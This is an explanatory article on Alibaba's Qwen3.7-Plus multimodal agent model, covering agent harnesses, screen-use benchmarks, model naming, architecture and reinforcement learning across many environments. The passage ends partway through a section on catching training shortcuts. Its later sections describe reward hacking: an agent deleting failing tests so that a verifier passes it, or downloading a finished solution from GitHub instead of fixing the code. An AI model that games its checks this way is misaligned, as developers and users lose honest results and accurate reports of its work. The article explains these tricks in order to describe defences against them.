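# Qwen3.7-Plus: Alibaba's multimodal agent model of June 2026

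## What a multimodal agent is and how Alibaba names its models

Qwen3.7-Plus is an AI model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group. Alibaba's Qwen team launched it on 2 June 2026, as TMTPOST reported in *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.7-Plus Multimodal AI Agent Model* (2026). It takes in text, images and video and writes text. Alibaba Cloud calls it a hybrid agent, meaning that it can mix clicks on a screen with typed commands within one task.

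### One task, by mouse and by command

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, here text, pictures and video. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, in which it receives an observation, chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task ends. The model only produces text, so separate software, called a harness, passes it the observations and carries out the actions. Qwen3.7-Plus works with the harnesses Claude Code, OpenClaw and Qwen Code, according to The Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen launches Qwen3.7-Plus multimodal agent model*.

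Alibaba Cloud's *GUI-Plus*, a guide to a related model, gives a worked example. The harness sends the model a screenshot of a desktop, the request "Open the browser for me" and a list of fifteen permitted actions, including clicking, dragging, typing, scrolling and waiting. The model locates the browser's icon and returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names an action and its details. In this case the action is `left_click` at `[2530, 314]`, which is 2,530 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 314 from the top. The harness clicks there and sends back a new screenshot. If the browser has opened, the model can return `terminate` with the status "success". If the browser is still loading, the model can return `wait` and then work from a fresh screenshot. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* describes the same division of work, in which the model returns the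 parameters of a click and the developer's code performs it.

Images make up most of the cost. A token is the unit of text or image data that a model processes and that users pay for. In the Chinese version of the guide, Qwen's *GUI-Plus 界面交互*, the browser request uses 7,750 input tokens, 6,743 of them for the screenshot, and the reply uses 36. To limit the total, the sample harness sends only the last four turns in full and reduces each earlier one to a line of text about the action, so a number that appeared on screen ten clicks ago is lost unless the model wrote it down. The guide is also inconsistent about coordinates. Its instructions tell the model to treat the screen as a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, but the sample reply gives a coordinate of 2,530, well outside that grid. The reply may come from an older version of the model. A harness that assumes the wrong coordinate system will click in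 the wrong place even when the model has found the right button.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalises this loop by treating a computer task as a partially observable Markov decision process (S, O, A, T, R). S is the set of states the computer can be in, O the set of observations and A the set of actions. The transition function T: S × A → S gives the state that follows each action, and the reward function R: S × A → [0, 1] gives the score. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and produces an action a_t, and the computer moves to state s_{t+1}, which yields the next observation. The task is partially observable because a screenshot leaves out parts of the state, such as the contents of a minimised window or an unopened file.

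The actions described so far use a graphical user interface (GUI), which has windows, buttons and menus. An agent can instead use a command-line interface (CLI), where it types text into a terminal and reads text back. It can then open a browser by typing `firefox`, without a screenshot or coordinates. The CLI saves more steps when a task is repetitive. To add a prefix to the names of 300 photographs, an agent with a mouse may have to select and retype each one, whereas `for f in *.jpg; do mv "$f" "trip_$f"; done` renames them all in a single action.

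Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, found that command-line agents don't always outperform GUI agents. They gave both kinds the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting states and automatic checks. The best GUI agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command-line agent, running the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. GPT-5.4 passed only 24.3% on the command line, although it took about 254 seconds per task, compared with 456 with the mouse. GUI agents did better at audio editing, presentations, video calls and web pages. Command-line agents did better at documents, computer-aided design, game development and visual design, where a command can directly edit the list of shapes, labels and connectors that makes up a diagram.

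However, the command-line agents were heavily restricted. Zhou and colleagues let them make changes only through a packaged set of commands for each application, and barred them from writing code that edited the files directly. Those packages could satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints. When the researchers added the missing commands, the command-line pass rate rose to 69.3%, which they treat as an upper bound because they used the checking programs to identify which commands to add. Missing commands therefore accounted for much of the deficit. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) is consistent with this. It gave one model identical operations through a GUI and through a text interface, and results on four sets of tasks differed by at most four points, with the GUI ahead on two.

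Speed is a more dependable advantage of the command line. On 343 tasks that could be done through either the command line or the screen, *OpenComputer* (2026) reports an average of 141 seconds for Claude Code, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 and 622 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working through the screen. The GUI agents still passed more tasks. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that on 45 phone tasks, command-line agents used about half as many steps as GUI agents and succeeded far more often. Those tasks were chosen to suit commands, such as filtering many items by several conditions, so the result shows where commands do better but not how often such tasks come up.

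A command is better when a suitable one exists and the job involves files, structured data or many items at once. The screen is better when the application has no such command or the user cares how the result looks. A hybrid agent can switch between the two partway through a task. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later Alibaba model, argues that mixing them is substantially more efficient than using either alone. The figures above make this claim plausible, but it comes from the company that sells the models.

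### Three tests of screen work

Working through a screen depends on grounding, which means finding the exact place on the screen that an instruction refers to. A model may work out correctly that it should press "Export" and still miss the button. ScreenSpot Pro isolates this skill. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenSpot-Pro*, collected 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-screen screenshot, from 23 professional applications such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB and from three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of the software captured the screens during their normal work and drew a box around each target. The model gets the instruction and the screenshot and must return a point. The point counts as correct if it falls inside the box, and the score is the share of correct points. (If a model returns a box of its own, the test takes the centre.)

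Targets in ScreenSpot Pro cover an average of 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the earlier ScreenSpot test. On a 3,840 by 2,160 monitor, 0.07% is a square about 76 pixels wide. Li and colleagues also found that one grounding model's score rose from 18.9% to 48.1%, with no further training, when a planning model narrowed the search to smaller and smaller crops of the screenshot. Two ScreenSpot Pro scores are therefore comparable only if both models could zoom in or neither could. The test also involves only one click on a still image, so a model could score highly and still be very bad at finishing a job with several steps.

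*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can finish jobs on a phone. It has 116 everyday tasks in 20 Android apps, such as creating a calendar event, sending a text message or setting a timer, and runs them on an emulated Pixel 6. Each task is a template filled with random names, dates and numbers, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising answers. In most cases a program checks the phone's files, databases and settings to see whether the event or message exists, so any route to the result counts. Two-part tasks can earn half marks. For example, an agent told to "turn on WiFi and open an app" scores 0.5 if it does only one of them. The step limit is typically twice the number of steps a person needed. People completed 80.0% of the tasks.

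Because AndroidWorld fills in task details at random, an agent's score varies between runs. Rawles and colleagues ran one agent three times with different random values and got 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, a spread of almost seven points. A gap of two or three points between models therefore means little unless the scores are averaged over several runs. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adds that the tasks vary only narrowly, since the test changes the details of a request but does not systematically change the look of the apps or the data already in them.

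The usual test for agents on desktop computers is OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. Xie and colleagues built the original from 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the mail program Thunderbird. Some tasks involve several programs. Each task has its own starting state and a script that checks the outcome, such as whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser or whether a table is correct. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit in some cases. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent earns the point on those by declaring failure. People completed about 72% of the tasks.

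Many of the checks were faulty. Websites had changed or had begun to block automated visitors, and some scripts rejected correct answers that their writers had not thought of. XLANG Lab, the research group behind the test, described the repair in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (July 2025). About ten people spent roughly two months on more than 300 reported problems, and for the tasks that were really broken, they mostly rewrote the checking scripts rather than the tasks. OSWorld scores from before and after the repair are therefore not directly comparable. The number of tasks also varies. Some companies report a total of 361, which leaves out eight Google Drive tasks that XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site warns may fail to start.

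A desktop score also depends on the step limit and on whether the agent may write code as well as click. The limit was 15 steps in the first experiments and 100 for the leading entries in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the ranking from August 2026. The ranking lists agents that only use the screen separately. The best of these had reached 86.0% by then, above the human figure, so the test has little room left to separate the strongest models. XLANG Lab has since published OSWorld 2.0, a different test rather than another repair of the first. It has 108 long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

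### Reading a Qwen name

"Qwen" is short for Tongyi Qianwen, the name WinBuzzer's *Alibaba Pitches Qwen3.7-Plus as Computer-Use AI Agent* (2026) uses for the team. Qwen is the name of both a family of models and a business unit. In March 2026, Alibaba placed the Qwen unit and Tongyi Laboratory in a new group, Alibaba Token Hub, led by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as Reuters reported in *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026). The laboratory builds the underlying models, while the Qwen unit builds a personal assistant for consumers, according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy*. In April, Wu made the laboratory a business unit too, led by Zhou Jingren, as CnTechPost reported in *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026).

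Model Studio, known in China as Bailian, is where Alibaba sells developers access to its models. Developers send requests from their own programs and pay by the token. Model Studio also offers other companies' models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, so a model available there isn't necessarily a Qwen model.

The number in "Qwen3.7-Plus" is the generation, with higher numbers for newer ones, and "Plus" is the tier. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* from February 2026 describes Max as its most powerful tier, Plus as a balance of performance, speed and cost, and Flash as fast and cheap. The tiers can be on different generations. For example, Qwen at one point recommended qwen3-max, qwen3.6-plus and qwen3.5-flash on the same page, so the top tier had the oldest number. A higher tier also doesn't always accept more kinds of input. Qwen3.7-Max works only with text, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*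 notes, while the cheaper Qwen3.7-Plus can read images.

A date at the end of a model name marks a snapshot, a version that Alibaba does not change. A name without a date refers to the current version. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-plus* page lists that name as equivalent to `qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26`. Using the dated name makes it possible to repeat a test on the same version later, as long as Alibaba keeps that version running.

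Some Qwen models have open weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and when Alibaba publishes them, others can download the model and run it on their own machines. The names of these models often give their size. For example, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them at each step of its calculation (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.5*). Qwen3.7-Plus is closed, meaning that its weights are not available, as The Decoder noted in its report on the launch. Alibaba Cloud does not disclose the size of its commercial models. A model's tier alone does not show whether it is open, because in August 2026 Alibaba published weights for a Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, for the first time. The downloadable version handled only text, though, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

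"Multimodal" refers to the kinds of input Qwen3.7-Plus accepts. It can answer questions about a photograph or video clip and write code for a web page that resembles a screenshot, but it cannot generate images or video. Alibaba has separate models for generating video, called Wan and HappyHorse.

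## February to April 2026: Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 bring vision into the main models

In 2025, Alibaba had separate flagship models for text and images. Qwen3-Max read only text, while Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, handled images such as screenshots. Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released on 16 February 2026, served both purposes. Qwen3.6-Plus, the direct predecessor of Qwen3.7-Plus, followed on 2 April.

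Qwen3.5 is also the best available guide to Qwen3.7-Plus's internal design, because Alibaba published Qwen3.5's weights and dimensions. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Qwen kept the same mixture of two attention mechanisms from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, including the 3.7 generation.

### Qwen3-VL: vision added to a finished text model

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into a grid of numerical features. A small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. A language model from the Qwen3 series then reads the visual tokens along with the text. The Qwen team first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens. It then trained all three parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens, including text-only data to protect the model's language ability.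 That seems to have worked, since the largest Qwen3-VL beat its text-only counterpart on most language tests.

The training data included screens from desktops, phones and websites, with tasks such as describing a button, locating it and completing a job in several steps. Unlike its predecessor Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL gives every position on a scale from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the image. The stray coordinate of 2,530 in Alibaba's GUI-Plus guide is outside that scale, which supports the suspicion that it came from an older model.

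### What early fusion changes

Alibaba says it used early fusion for Qwen3.5. In early fusion, a model trains on text and images together from the start, whereas in late fusion, developers add images to a model that has already learned from text. Alibaba's launch post does not give the proportion of images in the training data or when they were introduced.

Some researchers use "early fusion" more strictly. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) defines an early-fusion model as one that processes pieces of the image and text in a single network, which takes much more computation, memory and data. Qwen3.5 doesn't fit that definition, since Qwen's model card describes it as a language model with a vision encoder. Users who need only text can leave the encoder out to save memory. For Qwen3.5, "early" therefore refers to when images entered training.

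Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, measured the effect of this timing. They gave each model the same total amount of text and captioned images, and varied how much text it read before the first image. They tracked the loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token. With the data fixed, their formula makes the timing matter through only one term:

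shift = ± B₀ · N^(−γ) · ρ(R) · Φ

N is the number of parameters and B₀ is a fitted constant. R is the share of image data in the mix once training includes images, and ρ(R) rises from 0 to 1 as R does. Φ grows from 0 towards 1 as training on the mix continues. The shift raises the loss on text and lowers the loss on captions. A later start packs the images into a shorter period, so R is higher, and the model gets better at captions and worse at text. Liew and colleagues found that γ was 0.5 for captions and about 0 for text. A model four times as large therefore gains half as much on captions from a late start but loses about as much on text.

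The gain on captions also barely carried over to vision tests. Adding images after three-quarters of the text, rather than from the start, improved a one-billion-parameter model's results on two visual question-answering tests by only about 0.3 points each. It also lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, from 48.6% to 45.7%. These results favour Alibaba's choice, although the largest model in the study had 3.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Qwen3.5's total.

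Including images throughout training could also have slowed it down, because the encoder and the language model need different arrangements of chips. Alibaba reports that it arranged the chips for each separately and trained on mixed data nearly as fast as on text alone.

### 397 billion parameters, 17 billion at a time

Qwen3.5 is a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Much of each of its 60 layers consists of 512 small networks called experts. A router picks ten experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token. As a result, only 17 billion of the model's 397 billion parameters, or 4.3%, are active for any one token, whereas a conventional language model uses all of its parameters. The active share in the largest Qwen3-VL was 9.4%.

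This saves computation. Qwen3.5 has 1.7 times as many total parameters as that Qwen3-VL model but uses about a quarter fewer for each token. The design comes from an experimental model of September 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* reports that adding experts while keeping the number of active ones constant steadily reduced the training loss, so the idle experts still add to what the model can learn.

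They don't save memory, however, because every expert has to be loaded in case the router selects it. Willison put the download at 807 gigabytes, and Qwen's sample commands spread the model over eight graphics processors. Publishing the weights let companies and universities run Qwen3.5 themselves, but very few individuals could.

### Two kinds of attention

A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In standard attention, the model stores a record of every earlier token and compares the new token with all of them. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and the stored records grow with every token. This is a particular problem for screen agents. One screenshot took 6,743 tokens in Alibaba's GUI-Plus example, and 38 screenshots of that size would fill Qwen3.5's native context window of 262,144 tokens.

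Linear attention replaces the growing store with a memory of fixed size. Qwen3.5 uses a version called Gated DeltaNet, from the paper *Gated Delta Networks* (2024). For each token, the layer computes a key k, which works like a label, a value v, which is the content to store under that label, and a query q, which is the label to look up. The memory is a matrix S, and token t updates it as follows:

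S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave S unchanged. The part in brackets erases some of what the memory already holds under this key, and the last term writes the new value. β_t and α_t both lie between 0 and 1. β_t sets how much to erase and write, and α_t sets how much of the whole memory to keep. The layer then reads out S_t q_t. If the total in a shopping basket changes from 40 to 55, the layer can in principle overwrite the old figure, whereas simpler forms of linear attention would add the new one on top.

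A fixed memory cannot hold every detail of a long text. Alibaba Cloud describes linear attention as fast but weak at recall. It found that combining three Gated DeltaNet layers with each standard attention layer worked better than using either kind alone. Qwen3.5 repeats that pattern 15 times.

Based on the dimensions on the model card, the 15 standard layers store about 4 billion numbers for a full window of 262,144 tokens, or 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. If all 60 layers were standard, they would need 32 gigabytes for each conversation of that length. The 45 Gated DeltaNet layers together hold about 47 million numbers, however long the text is.

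Alibaba reports that Qwen3.5 generates text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens of context and 19 times as fast with 256,000. At the same context lengths, it reports that Qwen3.5 is 3.5 and 7.2 times as fast as the much smaller Qwen3-235B-A22B. More efficient attention should produce an advantage that grows with context length. But Alibaba also gave Qwen3.5 multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens ahead, so these figures don't isolate the effect of attention.

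### The specialists a general model had to match

Other teams were building models only to operate screens. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab published GUI-Owl in August 2025. Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, released UI-Venus-1.5 in February 2026, the same month as Qwen3.5. The table compares them with the two Qwen models, using the percentages each developer reported. The Qwen3-VL scores come from the Qwen3.5 launch post.

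| Model | Released | ScreenSpot Pro | AndroidWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | August 2025 | – | 66.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | September 2025 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 38.1 |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | February 2026 | 69.6 | 77.6 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 |

On AndroidWorld's phone tasks, Qwen3.5 roughly equalled GUI-Owl, a specialist model with 7 billion parameters, but trailed another specialist, UI-Venus-1.5, by almost eleven points. That gap is larger than the seven-point spread AndroidWorld's developers saw between runs of a single agent. Qwen3.5 also scored four points below UI-Venus-1.5 at finding targets on a screen.

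The large gain was on the desktop, where Qwen3.5 scored 24 points more than Qwen3-VL. Its grounding had improved by less than four points, which can hardly explain this gain, so better planning over many steps is a likelier cause. Alibaba attributes most of the improvement from post-training, the stage after the model has learned from its main body of data, to reinforcement learning on many more tasks and simulated environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Alibaba changed the fusion, the size and the reinforcement learning together, and no published test separates their effects.

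A hybrid agent also needs to work well in a terminal. Qwen3.5 scored 52.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 22.5% for the text-only flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was a few points behind that model on competition mathematics and slightly ahead on several tests of knowledge. By Alibaba's figures, then, adding vision did not weaken the model much on text tasks.

### Qwen3.5-Plus and its open counterpart

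Alibaba offered Qwen3.5 in two forms. Anyone could download Qwen3.5-397B-A17B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Developers who didn't want to run it themselves could pay for Qwen3.5-Plus on Model Studio. Both accept text, images and video, and produce text.

Alibaba's descriptions of how the open model relates to Qwen3.5-Plus don't quite agree. In its press release, Alibaba (2026) wrote that the open model was "also named" Qwen3.5-Plus. The model card describes Qwen3.5-Plus as the hosted version "corresponding to" the open one, with built-in tools and a default context window of one million tokens added. The open model can reach about the same length with YaRN, which rescales the model's position encoding, but Qwen warns that this may make it worse on short texts. It is unclear whether the hosted service ran exactly the published weights. Outsiders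 could still examine a model very close to the one Alibaba was selling, which they could not do with Qwen3.6-Plus or Qwen3.7-Plus.

### Junyang Lin leaves

On 2 March, Qwen announced four small Qwen3.5 models for devices such as phones, also with open weights. Two days later Junyang Lin, the team's technical lead, posted on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." He gave no reason. Pan and Chen of Reuters counted him as the third senior member of Qwen to leave that year. Hui Binyuan, a researcher who worked on coding, had left in January, and the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, resigned on the same day as Lin.

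Pan and Chen reported that Alibaba confirmed Lin's departure in a letter to staff on 5 March. In the letter, Alibaba also announced a task force to develop foundation models, under chief executive Eddie Wu and two chief technology officers. One of the technology officers, Zhou Jingren, would continue to lead Tongyi Lab. According to China Daily, Wu told employees that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy.

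The reasons for Lin's departure are much less certain. Willison (2026) suggested in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* that a reorganisation had triggered it, but said he had not confirmed this. The fullest account, Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, draws on reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. An unnamed source told 36Kr that Lin had been pushing since 2025 to bring together the language, image, video and code teams. Tongyi Lab was reportedly planning to split Qwen into separate units for pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, and to merge those units with other teams in the lab. The plan seems to conflict with what Lin wanted, but nobody has shown that he resigned over it. Managers told staff that the changes were an expansion and had nothing to do with internal politics.

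An investor told 36Kr that Qwen could fall six months to a year behind if the group left. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus four weeks later, but the release is weak evidence of how the departures affected Qwen, because the team had probably done much of the work on the model before Lin resigned.

### Qwen3.6 and the closing of the Plus tier

Like its predecessor, Qwen3.6-Plus accepts text, images and video and has a context window of one million tokens. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus* gives most attention to coding, but also describes the model reading a screen, deciding on the next step and carrying it out. (Its scores appear below, beside those of Qwen3.7-Plus.)

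By default, Model Studio discards the reasoning that the model wrote in response to earlier messages. A new setting, `preserve_thinking`, returns that reasoning to the model at each turn, which matters for long tasks. For example, if the model noted a price while looking at one page, it can still use the note after the harness has dropped the screenshot. Alibaba Cloud recommends the setting for agents and argues that it can even reduce total token use, because the model doesn't have to work things out twice.

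Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus, but it promised smaller open models within days. The first, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, came out on 17 April under Apache 2.0, according to noze's *Qwen3.6*. It has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and Qwen published results for it on reasoning about images and on coding. Alibaba also released the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, but offered the larger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview only through its own service.

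*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that the Max tier had been closed since late 2025, so the change in April was to the Plus tier. Lin resigned months after Max closed, so his resignation cannot explain that decision. It could have made closing Plus easier, since he had championed open models, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Most commentators give a financial reason for Alibaba's closed releases. Ding's Bloomberg report, *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit* (2026), says Qwen3.6-Plus was the company's third closed model in three days, and that closed models let Alibaba keep more control and charge more users directly. Alibaba had also raised some cloud and storage prices by up to 34% and was restructuring to earn more from AI. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days* adds that Alibaba's cloud division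 was under pressure from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

This explanation is plausible, though Alibaba's launch post gives no reason for withholding the weights. According to Cheng, feedback from outside developers helped Qwen improve quickly, and some organisations that adopted the free models later bought services from Alibaba Cloud. Keeping the small models open and selling access to the large ones would preserve some of these benefits. Alibaba has not followed this division consistently. It opened a Max model in August 2026, then kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

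## May 2026: Qwen3.7-Max and the training of the 3.7 generation

Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.7-Max, the text-only flagship of the new generation, at its cloud summit in Hangzhou on 20 May 2026. Developers could use it in Singapore through Model Studio from 26 May (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). Qwen3.7-Plus followed a week later, and The Decoder describes it as built on the text-only Qwen3.7. Alibaba Cloud's launch post for Max, *Qwen3.7*, is therefore the main public account of how the company trained this generation.

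In one demonstration from that post, Max steered a robot dog during a 20-minute session. Because Max lacks vision, it sent tool calls to a separate navigation model and to vision tools that Alibaba had built with a Plus model.

### Training in many environments

Alibaba credits much of Max's progress as an agent to environment scaling, or reinforcement learning across a growing number and variety of simulated workplaces. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an online explainer, divides such an environment into five parts: an instruction, a state that the agent can change, a set of tools, a verifier that scores the result, and a harness. A customer service environment might contain the instruction "refund the damaged lamp", a database of orders, commands for searching and editing it, and a program that checks whether the right customer got the right amount.

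A model that practises in only one shop can do well by memorising where that shop keeps its orders. Practising in hundreds of different databases, file systems and programs favours more general habits, such as inspecting an unfamiliar system before changing anything. Alibaba compares this to how language models learn to handle new text by training on varied text.

Alibaba began environment scaling with Qwen3.5 and says it improved the quality and diversity of the environments for Qwen3.7. It reports that this steadily raised Max's average rank across its agent benchmarks, putting the model in the top three and close to Claude Opus 4.6. Alibaba Cloud says none of the environments in those benchmarks appeared in training.

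Alibaba also reports that the gains on any subset of the benchmarks reliably predicted the relative gains on the others, or on the overall average. It takes this as a sign of general improvement, since a model that had merely adapted to one test would improve only on that test.

The pattern is evidence against narrow adaptation, but much weaker evidence that variety caused the improvement, because more training of any kind could raise many scores together. The subset's scores also partly predict the overall average simply because they are included in it. A better experiment would keep the amount of training fixed and change only the number of environments. Alibaba said it would describe the methodology in a forthcoming technical report.

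*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to that experiment. It used three older Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding. The researchers varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of trajectories (complete attempts at a task) one at a time, and kept the other two at saturation, where more of them would add little. They then fitted this formula to each:

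L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

L is the model's error and D is the quantity the researchers varied. K is a constant, and L∞ is the error that would remain however large D became. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the error falls as D grows. Doubling D would remove about 19% of this reducible error if α were 0.3, but only about 7% if α were 0.1. At all three model sizes, α was largest for environments and smallest for trajectories. When there were few environments, adding tasks made almost no difference.

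These results support Alibaba's strategy, although the models were small and the tasks did not involve using a graphical interface. They also suggest that a developer with thousands of tasks in one simulated shop should build a second shop before writing more tasks for the first.

### One task, many harnesses

Building environments is expensive, so Alibaba reuses their parts. It splits every training instance into a task, a harness and a verifier, and recombines them. For example, 100 tasks, 5 harnesses and 2 verifiers would give 1,000 combinations if every harness could run every task and every verifier could score it. A sixth harness would add another 200. Alibaba does not publish the real numbers. It says the harnesses include different versions of the same software, so the model also practises with tools that change over time.

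Mixing the components reduces the reward for tricks. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. One verifier runs the tests in the agent's own folder, and another copies the repaired program to a clean folder and runs the original tests there. An agent that deletes the failing tests gets 1 from the first verifier and 0 from the second. If each verifier grades half of the attempts, deleting tests scores 0.5 on average while a real repair scores 1, so training favours the repair.

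A model can also learn a different kind of shortcut from its harness. One harness may let the agent edit a file by line number, another may require it to quote the text it wants to replace, and a third may offer only a terminal. A model trained only with the first can come to depend on line numbers. If it trains on the same fault in all three, the skill that helps in each is finding the fault and working out the correction.

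A model could still learn a separate trick for each harness, because it can usually identify the harness from the tool names and instructions it receives. It normally cannot tell which verifier will score it, so varying the verifiers is the stronger defence. However, a trick that fools every verifier, such as downloading the correct answer, still earns a reward.

New harnesses also cannot replace new environments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* attributes most of the benefit of extra environments to "world diversity". A new harness changes the actions and feedback available to the agent, but the shop, its orders and the damaged lamp remain the same.

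Alibaba reports that Max performed consistently across harnesses on two tests. QwenClawBench reflects the kinds of requests people make of OpenClaw-style agents, and CoWorkBench has long tasks in fields such as finance, law and medicine. Alibaba created both, though it has published QwenClawBench. The launch post does not list the harnesses used in training, so Max may have done well because it was trained with the harnesses used in the tests.

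The scores in the post also come from several harnesses. Alibaba ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Terminus-2, NL2Repo with Claude Code, SkillsBench with OpenCode and the SWE-bench coding tests with its own software. Alibaba Cloud presents this variety as a sign that Max does not depend on any single framework. But Alibaba used each harness for different tests, so the scores cannot show how much Max's result on any one test would change with another harness.

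### Thirty-five hours on one kernel

Alibaba also trained the model for longer tasks, using what it calls Dynamic Cumulative Survival Games, in which early decisions affect later ones over more than a thousand steps. It tested the model on YC-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a startup for a year and has to hire staff, choose contracts and spot dishonest clients. Max earned $2.08 million in revenue, compared with $1.05 million for Qwen3.6-Plus and $352,000 for Qwen3.5-Plus. Part of that gap may be due to model tier, since Alibaba compared a Max model with two Plus models.

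In the most striking test of endurance, Alibaba asked Max to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one calculation on an AI chip. The kernel, called Extend Attention, is part of SGLang, software for running language models, and compares newly generated tokens with up to 32,000 stored earlier ones. While running it, the chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory, so a faster kernel has to move data more efficiently as well as calculate quickly.

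The chip was the Zhenwu M890, which Alibaba says Max had never encountered in training. Max began with a description of the task, SGLang's existing kernel and a script for checking and timing new versions. It had no manual for the chip, no example kernels and no earlier performance measurements. It had to write a version, compile and run it, find what was slow or broken, and try again.

Max continued for about 35 hours without human help. It made 1,158 tool calls and tested candidate kernels 432 times. It redesigned the kernel several times and was still finding worthwhile improvements after 30 hours. The final version was 10.0 times as fast as SGLang's.

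That figure is a geometric mean over several workloads. For n workloads with speedups s₁ to sₙ, it is (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ)^(1/n). Speedups of 5 and 20, for example, have a geometric mean of 10 and an ordinary average of 12.5. The geometric mean gives less weight to one exceptionally good result.

Alibaba gave the same job to four other models. It also ran KernelBench L3, a set of 50 kernel problems, on an Nvidia H100 AI chip. The second column of figures shows the share of those problems on which a model's kernel was faster than the output of torch.compile, the PyTorch library's automatic optimiser.

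| Model | Speedup on the M890 | KernelBench L3 problems accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10.0x | 96% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.3x | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.0x | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.3x | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.1x | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 98% |

The M890 comparison includes no American model. On KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved one more problem than Max, so Max's lead on the M890 may not extend beyond the Chinese models that Alibaba chose.

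The M890 results also reflect both skill and persistence. Alibaba ended a session after five consecutive rounds without a tool call. Some models stopped early this way, but Alibaba does not report when each one did. Prompting them to continue might have narrowed the gap, although an agent that keeps working without a reminder is more useful for unattended work.

T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, introduced the M890 the same day Alibaba unveiled Max, so Max's training data plausibly included little or nothing about the chip. But SGLang's kernel, the starting point, may also have been poorly suited to such new hardware, which would make a large speedup easier. Alibaba doesn't report what an experienced engineer achieved on the same job, or whether repeated runs gave similar results.

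*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* points out that this was an internal test without independent confirmation. Alibaba nevertheless said in its press release that Max could run for up to 35 hours "without performance degradation". One successful run shows that this is possible when a script can measure every attempt. Many office tasks have no such script, and an agent could spend hours pursuing a mistake.

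### Catching shortcuts during training

An agent that can work unsupervised for hours has time to look for ways around its task. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers intended. Programming tasks taken from real projects are especially vulnerable because the correct solution may already be on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent that downloads it will pass every test without fixing the code itself.

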